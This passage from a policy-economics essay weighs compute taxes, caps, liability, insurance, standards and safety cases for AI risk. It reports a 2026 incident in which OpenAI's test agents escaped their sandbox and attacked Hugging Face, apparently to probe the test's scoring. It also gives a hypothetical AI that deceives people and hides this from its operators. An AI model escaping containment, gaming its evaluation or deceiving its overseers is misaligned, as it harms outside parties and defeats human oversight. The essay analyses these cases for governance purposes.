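| Installed chips | Yes, over several years as they fail or owners replace them | Yes, if the authorities can find them |
| Deployed systems | Only when operators retire them | Usually, if the developer runs them on its own servers |
| Safety knowledge | Partly, if new systems work differently from old ones | No, which in this case is an advantage |

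With a discount rate of 5 percent and no growth in damages, the persistence factor is 21 for something permanent, such as released weights. It is 2.6 for chips if owners retire a fifth of them each year, and 1 for a system its developer shuts down within the year. The same slope of yearly damage therefore favors a cap much more strongly for released weights than for systems a developer can switch off.

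A lab that trains a dangerous model can still delete it, but the lab permanently loses control of the model if it publishes the weights or a thief copies them. A tax on training compute is the same in either case. A regulator would need a separate charge for release or for poor security to price the difference.

Obsolescence reduces the danger from a released model less than decay would. A model that can help design a pathogen can still do so after better models appear, and it may become more dangerous as people find ways to improve its performance.

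The danger from released weights also depends more on what the models can do than on how many there are, unlike the damage from carbon, which grows with each ton. If one public model can already help an amateur build a weapon, a second model with the same ability adds little danger, but the first model with a new ability may add a great deal. A limit on the capabilities of released models therefore fits this risk better than a yearly cap on the number of releases.

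Safety knowledge is the only item in the table that mainly reduces harm. Delaying dangerous training gives this knowledge time to grow, a process Gan has modelled. But some safety research requires studying powerful models, so a cap that held back those models could also slow the growth of safety knowledge.

### How much one year adds

Suppose training compute grows fivefold each year. For every unit that labs use this year, they used a fifth of a unit last year, a twenty-fifth the year before, and so on. The total is 1.25 units, so the latest year accounts for 80 percent of all the training compute ever used. In general, if use grows by a factor of G each year, the latest year's share is 1 − 1/G.

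Newell and Pizer put the growth of carbon emissions at 1.5 percent a year. If emissions had always grown at that rate, the latest year's emissions would be only about 1.5 percent of all the carbon ever emitted. The other growth rates in the table are assumptions chosen for comparison.

| Yearly growth | Latest year's share of the total | Latest five years' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent (carbon) | 1.5% | 7% |
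| Twofold | 50% | 97% |
| Threefold | 67% | 99.6% |
| Fivefold | 80% | 99.97% |

If a carbon tax is too low and one year's emissions are 10 percent higher than planned, cumulative emissions rise by about 0.15 percent. The same error raises cumulative training compute by 8 percent if compute is growing fivefold a year. If a compute tax stayed fixed for five years, nearly all the training compute ever used up to that point would have been taxed at that rate.

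This undermines the usual reason for thinking that marginal damage is flat. AI may have the persistence that favors a cap without the large inherited stock that favors a tax. The stock of compute before the latest year was only a quarter of that year's flow, far below the ratio of 20 in Newell and Pizer's result about deep cuts. A cap on AI could therefore make sense even if it required only modest cuts. AI would also reach a distant threshold sooner than carbon would. At a constant rate of emissions and with no decay, the excess carbon in the air in 1998 would have taken about 34 years to double, while a total that grows fivefold each year doubles in about five months.

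But a large yearly share does not by itself make marginal damage steep. If every unit of compute adds the same danger no matter how many came before it, marginal damage is flat and a tax works well. The share also shrinks quickly if growth continues. This year's compute would make up 16 percent of the total next year and about 3 percent the year after, so an error in a one-year policy matters mainly for harm that comes soon.

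Total compute may also be the wrong stock to count. Most models from ten years ago are no longer in use, and ten training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP do not produce the model that one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would. If the danger comes from the most capable model, total past compute is a poor measure of it. The number of published methods may be a better measure for some risks, and it probably grows more slowly than compute. If the number of useful methods grew by 20 percent a year, only 17 percent of them would date from the latest year, and the carbon argument for a tax would regain some force.

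### The danger of waiting and the danger of advancing

Some harm from AI grows with time even if capability stays the same. Each month that criminals can use a model gives them another chance at a successful attack. This is state hazard, the danger of remaining at a given level of capability. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a new level, such as the chance that the first system with some new ability escapes its developer's control. Waiting adds to state hazard, but it may reduce step hazard if people use the time to prepare.

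With a state hazard of 0.5 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent after one year and 4.9 percent after ten. Each year adds almost the same amount, so marginal damage over time is nearly flat. A yearly operating charge equal to the expected harm would suit this hazard. A cap on the number of copies would work better if the hazard rose steeply with the number running at once.

A yearly operating charge does little to reduce step hazard, because a firm takes that risk once, when it advances. The charge has to apply to the step itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a step taken today has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe whose harm people value at $1,000 billion, and each year of safety research halves that chance. Waiting costs the firm $6 billion a year. The last column adds a state hazard of 0.5 percent a year, which costs $5 billion a year in expected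 harm until the firm takes the step.

| Wait before the step | Expected harm from the step ($ billion) | Total with the cost of delay ($ billion) | Total with state hazard as well ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One year | 10 | 16 | 21 |
| Two years | 5 | 17 | 27 |

Without state hazard, the best choice is to wait one year, and a firm that had to pay the expected harm from the step would also wait. With state hazard, it is better to advance at once. This assumes that the new system ends the old danger, perhaps by strengthening defences. If the danger comes from weights that are already public, it may well continue after the step, in which case there is no reason to hurry. A cap on further progress would not reduce that danger either, since people could go on misusing the models they have.

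Racing makes the charge on the step less effective. Suppose there is no state hazard, but waiting a year costs the firm $11 billion, of which $5 billion is a prize that would go to a rival. Advancing now would cost the firm $20 billion and waiting would cost it $21 billion in total, so it advances at once, although society would still do better to wait. The regulator could raise the charge for advancing immediately to offset the prize, if it knew how large the prize was, or it could ban the step for a year. But if the safety research failed, the firm could still advance when the ban ended, with the chance of catastrophe still at 2 percent.

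## Liability and compulsory insurance as a price on risk

A regulator has to estimate how dangerous a step is before charging a firm for taking it. Liability avoids this because a court measures the harm after it happens. The firm still has to estimate the danger in advance, but it can use everything it knows about its own models.

### How liability sets a price

In the earlier example where the best amount of compute was six units, a firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would choose six units without a tax or cap. If compute proved more valuable than expected, the firm would move to the new best amount. A tax would lead it to use too much, and a cap would hold it to too little. Liability works better because the firm's payments follow the whole damage curve, while a tax charges the same for every unit. A liable firm also responds to news about danger, which a taxed firm does not.

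*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability suits AI better than a tax set in advance. The danger from AI depends on what each lab does, and victims can often identify the system that harmed them. By contrast, a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. Weil adds that liability does not require the government to know which precautions work, because labs that expect to pay for harm have a reason to find out.

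### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Suppose a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 million, so taking the risk should cost the firm $100 million. But a firm with $50 billion in assets can't pay more than that in damages. Its expected liability is therefore $5 million, or 5 percent of the expected harm, and it falls to zero if the catastrophe would leave no court to enforce a judgment.

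Economists call a firm judgment-proof if its assets can't cover the harm it causes. If the loss is L and the firm's assets are A, the firm faces only A/L of the expected harm. In the compute example, a firm that faced 5 percent of the harm would use about 9.7 units, hardly fewer than the ten it would use with no liability.

The firm also has little reason to make a catastrophe smaller. A safeguard that halved the loss to $500 billion would reduce expected harm by $50 million, but the firm would gain nothing because the remaining loss would still bankrupt it.

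### Shavell's conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that matter when a society chooses between relying on liability and regulating safety directly. The last column of the table applies them to catastrophic AI risk.

| Condition | When it favors liability | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Firms understand the risk better than the regulator | Favors liability, although labs do not understand the risk well either |
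| Ability to pay | Firms can pay for all the harm they cause | Favors regulation |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can find out who harmed them and sue | Favors regulation if the harm is hard to trace or the courts stop working |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts seldom have to act | Unclear, because there are few labs to supervise but trials would be highly technical |

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little and firms may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. For AI, the case for adding regulation grows with the size of the possible harm, since a lab that could pay for a $10 million accident in full could pay for only a small part of a $1 trillion one.

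### Weil's proposal

Weil wants to change liability law so that it also covers harms too large for anyone to pay for. Under US law, people who sue an AI developer usually have to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Weil would apply strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas.

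He would also expand punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If an AI system caused limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would also pay for the catastrophic risk, while it still had the money to do so.

His example is an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a risky drug trial and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

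The $2 billion award makes the developer face the full expected harm only if such an accident was certain to happen and reach court. Otherwise, the award has to be larger. The firm with $50 billion in assets and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss should face an expected charge of $100 million. If there is a 1 percent chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit, the award has to be $10 billion. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the award has to be $100 billion, which the firm cannot pay. The scheme can charge this firm the full price only if these smaller accidents, or warning shots, are at least 20 times as likely as the catastrophe.

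Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if firms expect few warning shots. In comments on his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also acknowledges that firms might prevent small accidents without making catastrophes much less likely. He would therefore base the award partly on how much the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

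These punitive damages require an official estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which ordinary liability does not. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he discusses an alternative from the economist Robin Hanson, a formula that would increase punitive damages for each item that applied on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil considers the formula arbitrary and expects courts would still need to use judgment, since many of the items are matters of degree.

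The last part of the proposal is compulsory insurance, and the required amount would rise with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if an insurer would sell it an affordable policy or investors would put up enough money for it to self-insure. In the interview, Weil suggests combining this with licensing, so that a regulator would decide how much insurance a system needs instead of whether to allow it.

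### Objections and replies

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that lawsuits should supplement regulation but cannot replace it. Victims have to show what caused their injury, yet someone whose bank details a criminal steals may never learn that the criminal used AI. Judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider it unfair. Cases can take years or decades, and most end in a settlement, so courts develop new rules slowly.

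They also warn of a winner's curse, in which the companies that build most eagerly are those that most underestimate the danger. Liability affects a firm's decisions through the firm's own estimate of the risk. If the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and the firm believes it is 1 in 100,000, the firm accounts for only a tenth of its expected liability.

Weil answers that a legislature could write the new liability rules in advance, so firms would not have to wait for court decisions. Insurance would help with the winner's curse by giving the insurer, a more cautious company, a say in whether a system is safe enough. He accepts that lawsuits cannot address some harms. For example, if one lab published a model that helped its rivals catch up, and the extra competition led another lab to release something dangerous, no court would hold the first lab liable.

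Another disagreement concerns innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage AI development whose benefits to outsiders exceed its harm. Weil would have the government subsidize those benefits directly. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that legislatures are unlikely to create sufficiently precise subsidies, and that negligence law already lets courts weigh the benefits of releasing a model against its risks.

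Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can give a firm worse incentives than negligence does when a catastrophe would bankrupt it. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets must choose among three levels of safeguards against a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns of the table follow from his numbers.

| Safeguards | Cost ($ million) | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to others ($ million) | Firm's expected cost under strict liability ($ million) |
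|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Under strict liability, the firm chooses the basic safeguards, although the comprehensive ones are best for society. Under negligence, if the firm were sure that a court would accept the advanced safeguards as reasonable care, it would prefer them to the basic ones, because choosing them would cost it only $50 million.

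Ramakrishnan writes that negligence also gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive safeguards, but judging by his own numbers, this would not be enough. Those safeguards cost the firm $200 million even if they protect it from all liability, while the basic ones cost $60 million even if a court is certain to find them negligent. Liability cannot make a firm spend more on safety than it expects the spending to save. A government that wants comprehensive safeguards in this case would have to require them.

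Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that Weil's proposed punitive damages may be unconstitutional, that small harms linked to catastrophic risks may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of the link would vary widely. Firms might then decide that good lawyers are a more reliable investment than safety measures.

### What nuclear insurers did

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a catastrophic technological risk. The Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957, requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and limits their liability. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays roughly the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses beyond that.

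*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends a similar system for AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes and near misses. The law would cap each developer's liability well above what the developer could pay by itself, and would require insurance. A cap makes the risk insurable. Trout doubts that raising the cap far above a figure such as $200 billion would make firms more careful, and thinks it would only reduce AI development. But less development may be the right response to a catastrophic risk, as in the compute example, where the entire benefit of liability came from using fewer units.

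According to Trout, nuclear insurers did more than pay claims. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on liability cover for harm to outsiders, modelled how accidents could happen, sent engineers to inspect plants, and shared its findings and recommendations with plant owners. A monopoly keeps the benefit of such work, whereas competing insurers might hesitate to pay for it because their rivals could copy it.

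The industry also has a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. The insurer requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practices. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

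This is good evidence that insurers and industry bodies can influence safety, but weaker evidence that insurance made nuclear power safe, because federal regulators were imposing strict rules at the same time. The fee the government charged for its own cover probably did little to improve safety. Trout notes that the government based this fee on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more carefully.

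Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI mainly because regulators know how to make power plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He therefore thinks developers should bear the extreme risks that Price-Anderson passes on to the public. Price-Anderson's coverage is also far too small, since its first two layers together would cover only about 1.4 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

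AI labs also have more reason than nuclear operators to keep secrets from one another, because a lab that shares details of its models may help a rival overtake it, while a nuclear operator loses little by telling another how to prevent an accident. Making labs share the cost of each other's accidents, as nuclear operators do, would at least give them a reason to watch each other.

### Insuring AI

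Insurers prefer losses that happen by chance, have a known maximum and can be estimated. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts such criteria from a 1982 list. An AI catastrophe fails at least two of them, because it has no obvious maximum loss and there are no past losses from which to estimate its probability.

The available cover is small compared with such a loss. Weil said in 2024 that policies tended to stop at around $10 billion. If a firm with $50 billion in assets faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, buying that much cover would cost it $1 million, assuming the premium equalled the expected payout. Its total expected cost would rise from $5 million to $6 million, still far below the $100 million of expected harm. Compulsory insurance would raise the expected cost by a larger proportion for a startup with few assets.

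The main benefit of compulsory insurance would probably come from the insurer's scrutiny. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurers have sometimes failed to achieve this because they underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged clients to comply only on paper. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favors a mandate for catastrophic risks only, with one specialized insurer or mutual covering the major developers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by buying insurance from a company it owns.

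Such cover is unlikely to appear without government action. Trout writes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Insurers may also face "silent" exposures, where they may have to pay for an AI accident they never priced because the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that the government pay for losses above a set level, which would also guard against insurers suddenly withdrawing cover. In return, the government could demand better security or charge premiums. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits.

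Trout's earlier paper on uninsurable risks proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts and the developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than other respondents had predicted, which is meant to reward honesty. The fee would work even if nobody survived to sue, because the developer would pay it in advance. But it is a tax, as Trout acknowledges, and setting it requires the advance estimate of danger that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

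### The law in 2026

In the United States, liability for AI still rests mainly on state negligence law. Ramakrishnan reports that courts have begun to hear the first large group of lawsuits over general-purpose models, many alleging that chatbots encouraged users to kill themselves. New state laws on AI liability mostly address harms of this kind. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead address catastrophic risks, by requiring developers to adopt and disclose safety protocols. A developer that broke such a law might find it harder to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

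Some proposals would reduce developers' liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes that developers certified by a government-approved private body be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this protection would give developers less reason to do more than certification requires.

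### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in an August 2026 investigation that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Hugging Face has the clearest claim, for the cost of investigating the breach and repairing its systems, and for any business it lost. Its users could claim only if they showed that the breach had harmed them too. People exposed only to the risk of something worse would have no claim. If Hugging Face settled privately, no court would assess that risk.

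In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which a computer worm escaped during a test of an AI model, and suggested that the developer could be liable for careless containment. Hugging Face could make a similar argument, although OpenAI could reply that it had taken reasonable precautions. Strict liability would remove that defence. Purely financial losses might be harder to recover under present law, since Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend negligence to cover them when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer.

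Proving who caused the breach would be easier than usual because OpenAI investigated its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and according to OpenAI's incident report, the company found four days later that its agents had likely carried it out. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks in this way. A large charge for near misses would make that problem worse unless the law also rewarded disclosure or punished concealment.

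Under Weil's proposal, the charge for the near miss would depend on how likely the same test was to cause a catastrophe. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI's experts could argue that agents with such a narrow aim were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Hugging Face's experts could respond that agents willing to attack an outside company might have attacked a more dangerous target. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance would justify a charge of $1 million, and a one-in-a-thousand chance would justify $1 billion.

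The court would also have to ask which precautions would have prevented the breach. Better isolation of tests might also prevent much worse accidents, which would support a large award. A change that only stopped the agents from targeting the scoring would do less to prevent a catastrophe, which would support a smaller award. Under present law, Hugging Face could recover more than its actual losses only if it first showed that OpenAI had acted maliciously or recklessly. Otherwise, OpenAI would pay nothing for the near miss.

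## Required safeguards and performance standards

A government can require developers to take precautions before anything goes wrong, whereas a court examines those precautions only afterward. The government can still let developers build as many systems as they like.

### Naming a safeguard or setting a result

Some rules require a specific safeguard, as US law has done with seat belts in new cars since 1968. Others set a performance standard, such as how well a car must protect its passengers in a crash test, and let the manufacturer decide how to meet it. For AI, a rule could require developers to train models without internet access, or require that fewer than one in 10,000 of a model's attempts to escape its test environment succeed.

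Inspectors can easily check whether a required safeguard is in place, but the regulator must first know which safeguards work. Arbel (2026) writes in *Catalytic Regulation* that AI does not yet have its equivalent of the three-point seat belt. He also writes that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with a model's general capability, so a lab can mistake a more capable model for a safer one. A performance standard therefore needs a safety test whose scores don't rise merely because a model is more capable.

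Under a licensing system, an official can also refuse permission. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a mid-2026 essay by a former White House staffer, argues that the United States had drifted into licensing without telling anyone the requirements. The essay says the government withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a few US companies. Developers can't plan to meet requirements they don't know, but an official who can refuse a licence can respond to a danger that a published standard left out.

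### Care and activity

Economists distinguish between care, meaning the precautions taken per unit of activity, and the amount of activity. Total risk is the risk per system multiplied by the number of systems. If safeguards halve the risk per system while the number of systems quadruples, total risk doubles. The safeguards could cause some of that growth, because customers will give more work to systems they trust.

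To see when a standard is enough, suppose the n-th AI system is worth $(100 − 10n) million to the industry and causes $40 million in expected harm. An effective safeguard costs $10 million per system and reduces the expected harm to $10 million. A weak one costs $5 million and reduces it to $30 million. The regulator taxes or caps the number of systems regardless of their safeguards, so neither policy gives firms a reason to add safeguards.

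| Policy | Systems with effective safeguard available | Net benefit ($ million) | Systems with weak safeguard available | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Tax of $40 million per system, or a cap of six | 6 | 180 | 6 | 180 |
| Safeguard required | 9 | 315 | 9.5 | 166 |
| Safeguard required, with a tax equal to the remaining harm | 8 | 320 | 6.5 | 211 |

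Requiring the effective safeguard achieves almost as much as the best policy, even though the industry runs one system too many. Requiring the weak one does worse than a simple tax or cap. If the safeguard leaves harm of h per system and marginal private benefit falls with slope c, failing to limit the number of systems costs h²/(2c). That is $5 million for the effective safeguard and $45 million for the weak one.

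A standard also leaves firms free to respond to surprises, as a tax does. If each system is worth $20 million more than expected, the industry adds two systems under a standard or a tax, and none under a cap. Like a tax, a standard by itself is therefore a poor choice if harm rises steeply with the number of systems in use.

Expensive safeguards do reduce AI activity somewhat. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This raises the cost of using those models as much as a 20 percent tax on compute would, but the money goes to monitoring. If use of the models falls by one percent for each one percent increase in the price of compute, the monitoring would reduce use by about a sixth.

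### Limits that grow with output

A standard that limits an average can increase the total harm it is meant to reduce. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) studied low carbon fuel standards, which limit the carbon emitted per unit of energy sold. A company can comply by selling less gasoline or more ethanol, so the standard acts as a tax on gasoline and a subsidy for ethanol, even though producing and burning ethanol also releases carbon. They prove that such a standard generally cannot produce the best outcome and may raise total emissions.

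In simulations of a US standard, emissions were unlikely to rise. Under one set of assumptions, a 10 percent cut in carbon per unit of energy reduced emissions by 45 percent. The main problem was the expense of the 10 percent cut, which ranged from $307 to $2,272 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. A version that divided emissions by past energy production, which companies could not increase, achieved the same reductions for $60 to $868 per ton.

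An AI company could dilute an average in the same way. Suppose a task done by an autonomous agent carries four units of risk and a chatbot task carries one. A company that does 30 of each has an average risk of 2.5 per task and a total of 150. If a rule limits the average to 2, the company can comply by halving its agent tasks, which reduces total risk to 90, or by doubling its chatbot tasks, which increases it to 180. Applying the limit to each kind of task separately would prevent this.

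*Indexed Regulation* (Newell and Pizer, 2008) treats a rate standard as a cap that moves with an index such as output. When the United States phased lead out of gasoline, it limited the grams of lead per gallon, so the total lead allowed depended on how much gasoline refiners produced. An indexed cap can do better than a fixed one because it can loosen when compliance is unexpectedly expensive. But the index may also move for reasons unrelated to compliance costs.

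Their test compares the index with the best quantity, the one a fully informed regulator would choose. It takes the standard deviation of each as a share of its average, divides the index's share by the quantity's, and then divides by the correlation between the two. The indexed cap does better than the fixed cap if the result is below about two. A result of one means the index moves the cap by the right amount, while a result of two means it moves the cap twice as far as it should and does no better than the fixed cap.

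Suppose a regulator is considering a compute cap that rises and falls in proportion to AI companies' revenue. The standard deviation is 10 percent of the average for the best amount of compute and 15 percent for revenue. The indexed cap is better than a fixed cap if 15 divided by 10, then divided by the correlation between the two, is less than 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the result is 1.7 and the indexed cap is better. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 3 and the fixed cap is better. Even if the index moves the cap by the right amount, a correlation of 0.9 makes it better than a tax only if marginal damage is at least 44 percent as steep as marginal private benefit.

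Revenue would probably be a bad index for catastrophic risk. Newell and Pizer note that a fixed cap becomes more attractive when the index and marginal damage rise together. If revenue grew because models had become more capable, the cap would loosen just as compute became more dangerous. They also assume that firms do not control the index, but a lab that could earn a larger allowance by selling more would have the same incentive to expand as the ethanol producers.

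### Where standards work and where they fail

A standard can do better than both a tax and a cap when the safeguard is known and easy to check, firms' costs are similar, and danger depends more on care than on scale.

A uniform rule requires the same reduction from every lab, even if some can reduce risk at lower cost. Suppose two labs must together remove ten units of risk. Removing x units costs one lab x² and the other 4x², in millions of dollars. If each removes five, the total cost is $125 million. If the first removes eight and the second removes two, the total is $80 million. The labs could save the difference by trading, as refiners did under the lead standard. If their costs were the same, they would gain nothing from trading.

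Rules that name specific safeguards can go out of date quickly. A rule written in early 2026 might have required labs to test dangerous models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed why developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company now also monitors its models across most settings and cuts training systems off from the live internet, neither of which such a rule would have required.

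Compliance can also become the goal. After 1997, South African schools came under political pressure to raise their pass rates in final exams. The rates rose, but the number of students who passed fell slightly. Holland and colleagues cite this as an example of what can happen when a rule targets a rate. An AI lab could likewise improve its incident rate by running many easy tests.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026 and argued that new rules would not be enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his view that moving from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. He wants labs to have overlapping protections against human error, as nuclear plants and busy airports do. This is one insider's account of one company, but he wrote the kind of documents that a safety standard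 would typically require.

### What current rules require

Most current rules for advanced AI require developers to have a process for managing risk and, in some cases, to publish it. They do not specify particular safeguards or set a permitted level of risk.

| Rule | Main requirements | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
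| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits | None, because the accord is voluntary |

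OpenAI (2026) published a single framework in May to show how it meets both the California and EU rules. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models the company uses internally that might get around human oversight.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state.

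A fixed penalty turns a standard into a price, because a firm can break the rule and pay. Suppose required safety work would delay a launch, costing the firm $50 million, and skipping the work carries a 50% chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $500,000, which on its own would not persuade the firm to comply. The EU's maximum fine for a firm with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million, which could be enough. Customers and courts may also punish a firm that breaks a safety law.

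The White House accord relies on audits and public pressure. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* calls that claim plausible, but says the agreements fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings just because they are unfavorable.

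### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system carries an acceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. A safety case works like a performance standard because the developer chooses the safeguards but must show that they achieve the required result. It becomes a licence condition if someone other than the developer can reject the argument.

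Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Feakins and colleagues think that most proposals for AI borrow the name but leave out much of the method. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe by reducing its dangers throughout its design, and tests are one part of the evidence. Under many AI proposals, developers would instead wait until a model exists and then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which the document only confirms what the developer already wanted to do.

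They also discuss AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks from the start of development. This answers his objection only if developers begin early enough to change the design.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star" because AI systems develop unexpected behavior as they become more capable.

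OpenAI's guidelines require a colleague to write a report looking for holes in each safety case. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, explains that the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader could each veto a training run. Training would also stop automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By November, however, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It said its new requirements were slowing releases.

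In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, because a list of known risks may leave out the one that matters. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if safeguards stopped it, since the attempt shows what the model would do if the safeguards failed.

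The people who hold the vetoes also work for a company that loses money when they use them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so its reviews can stop a product, but a less cautious lab could accept a weaker argument. OpenAI has called for international standards that would define good evidence and set a minimum level of rigor, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In December it went further and proposed that every lab demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding agreed levels of capability. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), says the proposal does not specify the first level or how a lab would pass.

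Even a numerical standard would depend on how far reviewers could trust the argument that it had been met. Suppose a safety case concludes that a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong, and the true risk would then be 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,700. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so finding a hidden mistake may do more good than adding another safeguard against a known danger. A hundred such runs would together carry about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe even if every argument were right.

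## Combining taxes and caps

Requiring a safeguard does not limit the total amount of activity, so a regulator who also wants to limit it needs a tax or a cap. Weitzman's formula compares a single tax rate with a single cap, but a government can use both at once.

### Permits with a minimum and a maximum price

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, worked out how to combine a tax with a cap. The regulator issues a fixed number of tradable permits. It pays firms a set amount for each permit they leave unused and charges them a higher amount for each unit of activity beyond their permits. No firm would sell a permit for less than the regulator pays for an unused one, or buy one for more than the charge it would avoid, so the permit price stays between the two amounts. This arrangement is a price collar, whereas a safety valve has only the upper limit.

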